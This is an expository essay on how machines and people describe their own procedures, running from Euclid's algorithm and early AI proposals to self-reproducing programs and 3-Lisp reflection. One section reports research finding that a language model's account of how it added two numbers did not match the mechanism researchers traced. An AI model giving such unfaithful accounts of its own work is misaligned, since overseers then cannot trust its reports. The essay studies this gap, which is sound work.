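# Self-explanation and self-description in learning and reasoning systems

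## Running a procedure and describing it

A procedure is a definite sequence of steps that turns an input into an output. Machines, animals and people all carry out procedures, and some of them can also describe the procedures they carry out. A pocket calculator can only carry out division, while a mathematics teacher can also restate the method, give the reason for a step, and predict that a pupil's shortcut will fail. The general term for what the teacher adds is self-description, meaning any representation that a system has or produces of its own procedures, states or tendencies. Execution is carrying out a procedure, with or without a representation of it.

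Computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about what self-description is worth to a machine. Suppose two systems give the same output for every input, but only one can say what it does and why. What is the difference between them, and does it matter? A simple arithmetic example makes this easier to think about.

### Euclid's algorithm and five things one can do with it

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both exactly. Euclid gave a procedure for finding it in the *Elements*, around 300 BC. In its modern form: divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder, then do the same with the smaller number and that remainder, and go on until the remainder is 0. The last remainder before the 0 is the answer. The University of Maryland's *The Eucliden Algorithm*, a set of course notes, has the run for 252 and 198:

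```
252 = 1 × 198 + 54
198 = 3 × 54  + 36
 54 = 1 × 36  + 18
 36 = 2 × 18  + 0
```

The remainders are 54, 36, 18 and 0, so the answer is 18. This list of remainders is a trace, the record of the steps taken in one run.

Running the procedure takes very little. Someone who had no idea what a divisor is could follow the instructions and arrive at 18.

Paraphrasing a procedure means restating it in other words or another language. Euclid's own wording uses subtraction instead of division. In the translation at Clark University's *Proposition 2*, the reader keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until what is left "measures" (divides exactly) the number before it. Starting with 252 and 198, this gives 54, then 144, 90 and 36, then 18, which divides 36. The division and subtraction wordings agree because division is repeated subtraction, though a person could swap one for the other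 without noticing that.

Explaining a step means answering a question about why it is there. For example, 54 may replace 252 because any number that divides 252 and 198 also divides their difference, 54, and any number that divides 198 and 54 also divides their sum, 252. The old and new pairs therefore have the same common divisors, and so the same greatest one. The trace shows only that 54 replaced 252. The justification, meaning the reasons why the steps are sound, has to come from somewhere else. An explanation is looser than a justification, since it depends on who is asking and can be wrong.

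Proving the procedure correct means showing that it works for every pair of numbers at once. Euclid did this in the same proposition that states the method. He showed that the last remainder divides every earlier number in the chain, including the two original ones, and then that no larger number can do so, since it would also have to divide that last remainder, which is smaller than itself. The modern guide at Clark University points out an assumption that he left unstated, namely that the process ends. With whole numbers it does, because the remainders keep shrinking and cannot go below 0, but a strict proof needs an axiom for this. (A certificate does a smaller job and confirms a single answer: since 18 divides both numbers and equals 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, no larger common divisor can exist.)

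Knowing why a procedure works helps people change it safely. Suppose someone running Euclid's algorithm on 252 and 198 allows negative remainders to shorten the run. Since 198 = 4 × 54 − 18, the second division now leads straight to 18 (the sign doesn't affect what divides it), and the run takes three divisions instead of four. This change is safe because the argument about common divisors holds for subtracting any multiple. If someone else halves both numbers whenever both are even, 252 and 198 become 126 and 99, and the answer comes out as 9, which is wrong unless it is doubled at the end. If a third person applies the method to lengths, which need not be whole numbers, every step remains sound, but the process may run forever. Euclid used this failure to stop as his test for two lengths that have no common measure.

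Someone who knows only the steps has to test these changes to see which do harm. With lengths, even testing would not settle the question, because a run that has not stopped yet might still stop.

### What a system computes and how it computes it

A description of a procedure can cover what it computes ("it returns the greatest common divisor") or how ("it divides and keeps the remainder"). The first description fits both Euclid's method and a search that tries every number from the smaller input downwards. A description can therefore be right about what a procedure computes but wrong about how, and checking the answers will not catch the mistake.

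A programmer writes the procedure that an ordinary computer program follows, so people can read it in the code. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, follows procedures that nobody wrote down. They come from training, which gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that the pressure to predict the next piece of text can organise a model's internal activity into something that works like a computation procedure, without an explicit blueprint. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn arithmetic on a clock face, but recovering the exact algorithm remains a challenge, as *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) observes. The procedure may also be one that no school teaches. *Language Models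 Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports an example, which its title describes.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million and their greatest common divisors, without giving them a method. With numbers written in base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of random pairs. This figure overstates how much it had learned, because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1. Of the possible answers from 1 to 100, the network got only 13 right.

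What it had learned was a list. The list holds the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, and the output is the largest number on it that divides both inputs. On Charton's reading these are the divisors that one can detect from the last digits of a decimal number. For 160 and 120 the rule gives 40, just as Euclid's method does. For pairs whose greatest common divisor is 18, it gives 2. So 252 and 198 should come out as 2, from a network that has agreed with Euclid on most of the pairs anyone tried. (Small networks can do better than this. A different mix of training examples took the base-10 network from 13 correct answers to 48, and the best set-up in any base reached 91.)

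Charton worked out these rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone. They describe almost completely what the network computes, but how it does so remains a plausible inference. The description is entirely Charton's, since the network outputs only digits.

Many language models will explain their own behaviour when asked, and judging those explanations requires two more terms. Faithfulness is the degree to which such a self-report matches what produced the behaviour. Suppose a language model outputs 18 for our pair and adds that it divided and kept the remainders. Euclid's method appears in many textbooks, so the model could describe the method correctly without having used it to get 18. Privileged access is a system's ability to know something about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs could not work out equally well. Charton's result suggests that this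 standard is hard to meet, at least for simple systems, because an outside observer can work out a lot from the inputs and outputs alone.

### Early hopes: McCarthy and Minsky

The idea that a machine should hold descriptions of its own procedures is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed a program called the advice taker. Earlier reasoning programs had manipulated sentences about logic or geometry, but their problem-solving methods were written in program code, which those sentences could not describe. McCarthy wanted the procedures described, as far as possible, in the language the program reasoned in. A person could then improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little knowledge of how it worked internally.

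McCarthy complained that the learning programs of the day could make only the simple kinds of change that a programmer had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to various features of a position, but McCarthy saw no way for it to discover an abstract principle of play. He listed five requirements for a system of human-like intelligence and concentrated on one, that interesting changes in behaviour should be expressible in a simple way. He held that before a program can learn something, it must "first be capable of being told it".

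McCarthy's claim that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it is false as a general law of learning. Charton's networks, which were trained to find greatest common divisors, are a counterexample because they learned divisibility by 5 although their only input was pairs of numbers, so nobody could have told them anything. But the same experiments also illustrate McCarthy's concern. In one run, with numbers written in base 1000, the network trained for 188 rounds of 300,000 examples before it gave its first few correct answers of 3, whereas a pupil who already checks for 2 and 5 needs only one sentence of instruction to start checking for 3 as well.

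McCarthy also compared two ways of giving instructions. Imperatives ("divide, keep the remainder, repeat") already form a procedure, and a machine carries them out faster. Declaratives ("subtracting a multiple of one number from the other leaves the common divisors unchanged") have logical consequences, depend less on their order, and make afterthoughts easier. The shortcut with negative remainders is one such afterthought, because it follows from the declarative sentence but does not appear in the imperative ones.

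In *Discussion of the Paper*, a record of the exchange that followed, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel joked that McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He also raised a serious technical objection, asking how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few relevant to the problem at hand. McCarthy replied that the conceptual difficulties already arose in his small example, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity. I think Bar-Hillel had found the harder problem, because twenty years later, in 1978, Jon Doyle, then a doctoral student at MIT, was still working on how an advice taker should control its use of what it has been told.

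In *Reflexive Interpreters*, Doyle (1978) argued that good advice to a program about what to do next is largely about the program's own situation. One of his examples is a rule for reorganising the data base whenever more than five options are open. A program can use such a rule only if it can describe its current behaviour and act on the description. Doyle distinguished a program's static knowledge of how it is built from its awareness of its current goals and activities. For Euclid's algorithm, this is the difference between having the text of the method and having a trace of the current run.

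Marvin Minsky, whom McCarthy had named as his partner on the advice taker, asked in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) what it would mean for a machine to have a model of itself. By his definition, one object is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions about the second. A person or machine asked about itself answers from its model of itself, so the answer can be no better than that model.

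Minsky pointed out that a machine can contain a complete model of itself without paradox. It can print out its full description and also use that description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It cannot analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first, but it can record a state and examine it later.

Minsky added an example from music, in which a beginner plays a piece very slowly, consulting the rules of notation for each note, and with practice stops consulting them and speeds up. He compared this to the difference between interpreting a program, which means decoding its instructions while it runs, and compiling it into fast low-level code beforehand. The slow way's one advantage is the chance to examine the next step before taking it. He closed by warning that the strength of a man's or a machine's convictions about its own mind is evidence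 only about its model of itself.

### Two answers

One answer to the opening question is that self-description makes no difference to the task. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, even if whoever finds it can say little about it. McCarthy granted that imperatives run faster, and Minsky's musician plays better once no longer aware of the rules. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, which covers a 2004 workshop held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri similarly conceded that a system can be adaptive and robust without an explicit model of itself. Charton's network also fits this view, because its problem was a poor procedure, and better training examples fixed much of it without any added explanation.

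The other answer is that the difference appears as soon as the questions or the task change. Amir and colleagues borrowed McCarthy's example of a fish, which swims well but cannot review its past swimming while at rest to swim better next time, or take instruction from a more experienced fish. They also distinguished self-explanation, the ability to recount and justify one's actions, from merely producing a processing trace, which many systems could already do.

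In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described a real case in which a group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated program text, full documentation and the first group's advice. In several major cases they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and found simple solutions within the existing structure. About ten years later, after other people had maintained the compiler without that advice, the old structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

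This is one man's report of experience, some of it second-hand, and it supports the second answer only in part. Running the compiler did not enable the second group to change it well, but neither did having a long description of it. Naur concluded that the original programmers had a "theory" of the program, an ability to explain it, justify its parts and respond to new demands. He thought no set of written rules could fully capture this ability. If he was right, a fluent description is weak evidence that whoever produced it could change the procedure safely.

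The two answers disagree mostly about what counts as the task. The first is hard to fault if the task is a fixed set of inputs, but the second is stronger if the task includes follow-up questions and later modifications. A defender of the first can reply that the makers may have the understanding, as they did with Naur's compiler, which translated programs well without any theory of itself. That reply is reasonable for written software, but it works less well for a language model, because nobody wrote the procedure and there is no original group to ask. The description has to come from outsiders who study the model, as Charton did, or from the model itself.

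## Doing without describing, and describing without doing

In 1945 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skill cannot in general depend on holding a description of the procedure. If he was right, a language model might add correctly without containing a description of how it adds, so there might be none to extract. Psychologists and computer scientists have since found people and machines that do things they cannot describe, and others that describe things they cannot reliably do.

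### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued that people can act intelligently without first considering a rule. His opponents, whom he called intellectualists, held that an action is intelligent only if the person considers some rule or truth and acts on it. Ryle replied that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. Doing it intelligently would therefore require intelligently considering another rule first, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. He compared this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

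Applying the rule raises the same problem. In Euclid's algorithm, a pupil divides the larger number by the smaller. To do this with 252 and 198, she has to see which is larger, and if she used another rule to compare them, she would have to apply that rule too. Ryle's own example is a chess player who memorises every maxim a better player can offer and can recite them all. He may still play badly, because he does not think of the right maxim when he needs it or cannot see how to use it.

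Ryle took a version of the argument about reasoning from Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Suppose a pupil accepts that any number dividing both 198 and 54 divides their sum, and that 18 divides both, but does not see that 18 divides the sum. Her teacher adds a third statement, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. She accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion, so the teacher adds another statement about all three, and so on. However many statements the teacher adds, the pupil must still draw the conclusion herself. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, not knowing an extra fact.

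The argument shows only that some skills must work without instructions. Many others could still depend on them. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the argument for someone following written instructions, who needs skills such as knowing how to use a screwdriver. If each of those skills needed instructions too, the series would never end. Ryle allowed that one can in principle always state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but he treated stating it as a separate performance, which can go well or badly in its own ways.

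### Rules that a person has but cannot state

In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that Ryle was wrong to assume that people must consider a truth before using it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it will open the door, without first thinking about that fact. If using knowledge doesn't require a separate act of considering it, the regress doesn't start.

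Stanley and Williamson proposed that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that this is a way to do it. The person must also grasp that way practically, since someone can watch a swimmer, know that those movements are a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Critics have complained that "practically" brings back the skill the theory was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* raises a different objection, that framing the debate in terms of inner states of grasping propositions begs the question against Ryle.

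Jerry Fodor had given a more mechanical answer in "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968). Most people who can tie their shoelaces cannot say how they do it. Fodor imagined a little man in the head who looks up the instructions for tying shoes and carries them out. An instruction may send him to more detailed ones, until he reaches elementary operations that the nervous system performs without looking anything up. A computer's circuits likewise carry out each basic instruction without consulting further ones. A rule inside a system can therefore drive its behaviour even if the system cannot state the rule.

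Ryle had anticipated the appeal to "implicit" knowledge and called it a shuffle. He said someone could know all the truths implicitly and still perform like a fool. That objection doesn't apply to Fodor's machine, because its stored instructions are connected to parts that execute them. But those parts apply the instructions without consulting further instructions on how to do so, as Ryle said something must.

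Fodor showed that a skill could rely on unstated rules, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular skill does. The dispute has limited bearing on how to judge self-reports, since Ryle, Fodor, and Stanley and Williamson can all accept that a person may be able to do something without being able to say how.

### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

Methods that people don't report are hard to study, because the usual evidence about someone's method is what they say. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern addressed this in 1998 with problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or can notice that the last two numbers cancel and answer 18 at once. The shortcut is much faster, so solution times give evidence of the child's method without relying on what the child says.

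In the study described in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006), 31 of 39 German second graders did not use the shortcut in the first session and went on to seven more weekly sessions. In four of those sessions, one group worked only on problems where the shortcut applies, while the other group also had ordinary ones such as 18 + 24 − 7. After each problem, the experimenters asked the children how they had solved it. They counted an answer as unconscious use of the shortcut if the child gave it within 4 seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have calculated.

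Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported it. Their solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three problems before the first unconscious use and under 3 seconds on that use. The lag between using the shortcut and reporting it was short, at least with steady practice. Siegler and Stern found that 80% of the group that saw only the relevant problems reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it.

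These numbers support the view that the gap between using a method and reporting it is real, but its nature is less certain. Siegler and Roberto Araya later built a computer model of the task that needed only two methods, calculation and the shortcut. The model starts to calculate, and with practice the shortcut interrupts the calculation earlier and earlier. If children work like this, a child who says "I added them" may be giving an incomplete account of what she did, by reporting a calculation she began but didn't finish, rather than inventing one.

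The model also has a rule that a child can report a method only once the number of times they have used it, multiplied by the average time it takes, passes a threshold. A child therefore can't report a quick new method at first. Siegler chose this rule to fit the children's behaviour, so the fit is not independent evidence that memory works this way.

Children who could report the shortcut did not always use it. When the practised group came back a week after first reporting it, fewer than 35% of them used it on each of the first four problems, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session. Children who used the shortcut successfully also did not necessarily understand its limits. In the final session they met lookalike problems, including some of the form A − B + B, where the shortcut works, and A + B + B, where it does not. The group with more practice used the shortcut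 more often on both kinds. A child who knew that the shortcut works because subtracting a number undoes adding it would have had a reason not to use it on A + B + B.

### Adults who gave the wrong reasons

The children used methods before they reported using them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected cases in which adults fluently explained their own responses but left out something that had influenced those responses.

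In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, one of which was "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answer (here, Tide), from an average of 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third agreed that they probably had. Even these reports matched the pairs' estimated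 influence poorly. For some of the eight target words nobody reported an influence, and for one of them more than twice as many students reported an influence as the pairs were estimated to have influenced.

People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. The experimenters gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without the passage and saw it only afterwards predicted almost the same effect.

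Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, which anyone else could also do. On this account, people have no privileged access to the causes of their judgments. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would have an effect were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings' position may have been only one of several causes of a shopper's choice, so a shopper who mentioned the knit could have been partly right. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies also could not rule out that people would sometimes report correctly, for example if someone interrupted them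 during the decision and told them to pay attention to it.

A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), goes further. It argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new data do not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead participants to expect or give a particular answer. It also rejects the comparison between participants and observers as evidence. This caution is reasonable, since two people can give the same answer when one knows it and the other guesses well. But that explains the Updike result poorly, because participants and observers made the same mistake.

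*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection to how people have read the stocking study. It argues that position is a cause of the decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. A shopper might correctly say that she compared the fabric of four pairs without knowing why the last one looked best to her. This distinction fits the work with children, which relied on them describing their steps right after each problem. Siegler cites earlier evidence that such reports are generally valid from the age of five. People may well be better at reporting steps than at identifying causes. But anyone who used the shoppers' stated reasons to predict sales from a rearranged table would still have missed the effect of position.

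### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A person's mental steps are hard to observe. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, but they still have to interpret it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They approximated the network with a version whose parts are easier to interpret, then traced which parts influenced the answer.

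Researchers found that a language model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

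In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found a related arrangement in four openly available models: two sizes of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. They looked for groups of neurons (the network's small computing elements) whose activity varied with the digits in one column, then transplanted that activity from one sum to another. In their illustration, the model is adding 347 and 231, which should give 578. They replace the activity of the group for the units digit with activity recorded during 261 + 512, which gives 773. This changes only the last digit of the answer, from 578 to 573.

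Such a transplant shows that a group of neurons affects the answer, which a correlation alone could not show. But the groups are not the whole mechanism. In the smaller Llama 3 model, transplants into one of the two numbers being added produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The larger model's rates were about half as high. The main experiments also left out sums that need a carry, which is the step Claude 3.5 Haiku described.

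Claude 3.5 Haiku's self-report is therefore a correct description of how to add, but not a faithful one of how the model added, at least if the traced paths are accurate. As with Euclid's method, a model can repeat the textbook account without having used it. (Tests with planted hints look for the same kind of mismatch outside arithmetic, and tests of internal access ask whether a model can report its own activity at all.)

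*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* suggests another way a system's description of its work can stop matching what it does. A small network learned arithmetic from solutions that worked from left to right in ordinary Indonesian sentences. At first it depended on the written steps, but later in training it also learned to retrieve intermediate results without working through them, much as Minsky's musician stops consulting the rules of notation. A network like this could keep writing the steps after it had stopped needing some of them.

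### Stating a rule and failing to carry it out

Claude 3.5 Haiku got the sum right, but *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes models that explain a method correctly and then get the answer wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, though both also correctly explained how to compare decimals by lining up the points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang also claims that models can teach the procedure for multiplication but cannot reliably carry it out.

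Zhang traces the problem to how language models learn. A model forms its representation of "9.11" from every context where the string occurs, including dates. When Zhang prompted a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, with "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day" and "tragedy", whereas those for "9.9 is a" included "number" and "decimal". Zhang also argues that the layers that must produce the result of a multiplication can only approximate it, so during training they come to store memorized patterns. Finally, a model trained to predict the next piece of text learns to predict explanations of multiplication and worked multiplications separately, and nothing makes the explanation guide the working.

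To support this last point, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems as instructions, as equations such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and as sentences about, for example, a worker who makes parts. Inside LLaMA2-7B-chat, the representations of the instructions were well separated from those of the other two forms. This is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because instructions and equations are different kinds of text, and their representations might be separate even if the instructions did guide the calculation. A better test would be to alter the instruction representations and measure the effect on the calculation, as Baeumel and colleagues did with digits.

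Zhang's own example also contains some counterevidence. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked through the same two decimals to illustrate the method, it correctly concluded that 9.90 is larger. The written procedure did guide the answer once the model wrote it out. Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or explicit reasoning aids, and the architectural argument should not extend to models that have them.

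Mancoridis and colleagues looked for the same split outside arithmetic in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. In their best-known example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fills a gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme, and then recognises the mistake. The pattern was common across the other models they tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They point out that examiners can test students by asking for a definition because people who can define a concept can usually apply it. If a model can define a concept without being able to apply it, its definition is not good evidence that it understands the concept.

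A model might fail at a task like this because it cannot recall the method at the right moment, as Ryle's chess player could not recall his maxims. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by putting the whole procedure in the prompt. Each problem gave two numbers and a list of steps such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and "S4 = S3 − S2", and the model had to return the last value. Averaged over 15 models, the share of correct first answers fell from 63% for 5-step lists to 20% for 95-step lists. Accuracy fell by almost 24 percentage points more when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

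The models were all openly available and ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. They also included DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, and members of the Qwen3, Olmo 3, Mistral, Nemotron 3, OpenThinker2 and Sarvam families. Large models also did much worse on longer lists, with Kimi-K2.5 and the OpenAI model each losing more than 55 percentage points between the shortest and longest.

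Part of this decline has little to do with losing track of steps. The share of responses that contained any readable answer fell by about 25 points, so missing answers could account for more than half of the drop. Repeated multiplication produced some results of more than 190 digits, and division by numbers close to zero magnified small errors. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues did not ask the models to explain the procedures, so their result shows a gap between having the text of a procedure and carrying it out, which is slightly different from Zhang's gap.

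The evidence on newer models is mixed and incomplete. Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, still declined steeply, but Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models. Newer models have replaced the versions of Claude and GPT used in the other studies, and a failure to compare two decimals in 2025 is poor evidence about their successors. Many current systems can also avoid the problem by writing and running a program. Panda and colleagues computed their reference answers this way, with about twenty lines of Python that read and perform each step. The code doesn't explain why any step is there, and it works the same way for 95 steps as for 5.

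## How a program reads and restates its own text

Written programs have one advantage over children and language models in describing themselves, because somebody has already put the procedure into words. The Python program that gave Panda and colleagues their reference answers is text that another program could search, copy or change. It is less obvious whether a program can do the same with its own text.

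### A program that holds its own text

A complete copy of a program inside that program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Programmers get round this by storing part of the text and computing the rest. These two lines of Python print exactly themselves:

```
data = 'print("data =", repr(data)); print(data)'
print("data =", repr(data)); print(data)
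```

The top line stores a string under the name `data`. The bottom line is the same text, run as code, and it uses the string twice. It first prints `data =` and the string in quotation marks (`repr` adds the marks), which reproduces the top line. It then prints the string without quotation marks, which reproduces the bottom line. This avoids a regress because the string contains only the bottom line, and the program constructs the top line from it.

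A program can also use its own text without printing it. If the bottom line joined the two lines and stored the result, the program could count its own characters or check whether it contains a division. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this is possible for any computation Q that takes the text of a program and a second input y. By his recursion theorem, some program e computes Q(e, y) when given y. A programmer can therefore begin any program with "let e be my own text" and be sure that some program carries out that instruction.

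The proof generalises the two-line example. For any program text x, let s(x) be the text of a program that stores x and, on input y, runs x on the pair (x, y). Writing s(x) is mechanical. Next, write a program d that takes a pair (x, y) and computes Q(s(x), y), and let e be s(d). Then:

```
e on y  =  d on (d, y)  =  Q(s(d), y)  =  Q(e, y)
```

In the Python example, the stored string is d and the two lines together are s(d).

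The theorem doesn't guarantee that e will be useful. Suppose Q runs the program it receives on y and adds 1 to the result. Then e would have to output a number one greater than its own output. No such number exists, and e runs forever, repeatedly starting new simulations of itself. Minsky's machine gets stuck in a similar way if it has to analyse every step before taking it.

In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates complete self-knowledge with a robot. The robot has a transparent front and faces a board, with a mirror to one side. It sees its entire mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal. Because the copy is outside the robot, it doesn't have to contain a further copy. The builder decides what the robot then does with this self-knowledge, which can be anything a program could compute. The copy shows every part of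 the mechanism but not what the mechanism is for, and Case calls this kind of self-knowledge "low level".

Case also reports a result by Jim Royer about control structures, which are ways of combining programs into new ones. Self-reference and "if-then-else" are both control structures. Neither is enough to build the other, but together they can build any control structure. Self-reference therefore gives a programming language ways to combine programs that branching cannot provide, but it does not change which functions those programs can compute.

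### Acting on a description of the current run

Doyle had also wanted programs to have access to how far their current run had got, which a program's text does not record. In the early 1980s Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, designed a version of the programming language Lisp in which a program can read this information as it runs.

Smith, in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, gave the example of someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when the canoe capsized, since a general description of herself would be useless. Her thinking must also be able to change how she paddles. Smith concluded that a useful self-description needs a causal connection from events to the description and from the description back to events.

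Smith's language, 3-Lisp, supports reflection, a program's ability to obtain a description of its own code or running state and act on it. A Lisp program runs inside another program, which Smith calls the processor. The processor tracks an environment, which records what each name currently stands for, and a continuation, which is what remains to be done with the value of the current expression. For example, while the processor works out 3 × 5 in 2 + 3 × 5, the continuation is "add 2 to the result".

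An ordinary procedure receives only its arguments. A reflective procedure receives the expressions in the call, the environment and the continuation, all as data. Two of Smith's shortest examples are:

```
(define THREE
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))

(define QUIT
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    'QUIT!))
```

`THREE` passes the number 3 to the continuation, so adding 11 and `(three)` gives 14. `QUIT` ignores the continuation, so the pending addition never happens and the whole computation stops.

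A longer example computes 2 + 3 × (4 ÷ (x − 1)), which divides by zero when x is 1. A reflective procedure first saves the continuation "add 2 to the result" and adds a new command, `punt`, to the environment. When the program finds that x is 1, it calls `punt` with the value 15. This drops the pending division and multiplication and passes 15 to the saved continuation, giving 17. In most languages the designers have to build in such an escape, but a 3-Lisp programmer can write one in a few lines.

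A 3-Lisp program's description of itself is causally linked to its execution, which an accurate description need not be. Lisp programmers could already write a Lisp processor in Lisp, and such a processor correctly describes how Lisp programs run. But someone who alters a continuation inside it changes only the program it is running, not the process underneath. Smith compared a disconnected account of this kind to a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that his story applies to himself. The 3-Lisp processor gives a reflective procedure the environment and continuation it is using, so the description is true when the procedure receives it, and changing it changes what happens next. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did not match the paths that researchers traced, and editing it afterwards would not have altered the sum.

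A reflective procedure must also run where it won't interfere with the computation it is examining. 3-Lisp runs it one level up, alongside the processor's own instructions. Those instructions are 3-Lisp code too, so another processor must run them, and another must run that one, without end. Smith argued that a finite machine can still implement this endless series of processors. Above the highest level a program has reached, every processor does the same standard work and holds no information of its own, so an implementation can leave those levels out until a program needs them.

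Weaker kinds of reflection are now common. A Java or Python program can look up its own procedures by name while it runs and call them. But reflection in any language reveals only what the language has terms for. A 3-Lisp version of Euclid's algorithm could read from its environment that its two numbers are 54 and 36, and from its continuation that a division comes next, but neither would contain the reason it is valid to replace the larger number with a remainder.

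### Why having the text is not enough

A program that has its own complete text may still be unable to work out what that text does. A property of the function a program computes is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as returning the greatest common divisor of every pair of numbers. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any such property, no general method can always determine from a program's text whether the program has it.

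The recursion theorem gives a short proof that no checker can always tell correctly whether a program computes greatest common divisors. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then write a program that obtains its own text and gives it to the checker. If the checker answers yes, the program outputs 0 for every pair of numbers, and if it answers no, the program runs Euclid's algorithm. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property of what a program computes, using one program that has the property and one that lacks it.

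Many questions about programs can be answered despite Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns the function a program computes, so questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains a division, can be easy. A checker can still be useful if it gives no answer in hard cases or handles only certain kinds of program. People can also prove that a particular procedure works, as Euclid did for his own. Programs can do this too, though reasoning about their own proofs raises further problems.

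### Two ways to paraphrase Euclid

People usually want a description that is shorter and clearer than a program's text. A paraphrase of Euclid's algorithm can give its goal, "find the largest number that divides both", or its method, "replace the larger number by the remainder until nothing is left". Both are accurate but useful for different things.

A programmer given only the words "find the largest number that divides both" might try every number from the smaller input downwards. For 252 and 198, her program would test 180 numbers before reaching 18, while Euclid's algorithm needs four divisions. Nobody would notice the delay on numbers this small, but on two 20-digit numbers with no common divisor above 1, her program would run for more than three centuries at a billion tests a second. Euclid's algorithm would need at most 100 divisions.

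The wording about remainders preserves the method but leaves out its purpose and which number to report at the end. Someone could follow it perfectly without realising that the result divides anything.

### Testing a paraphrase by rebuilding the code

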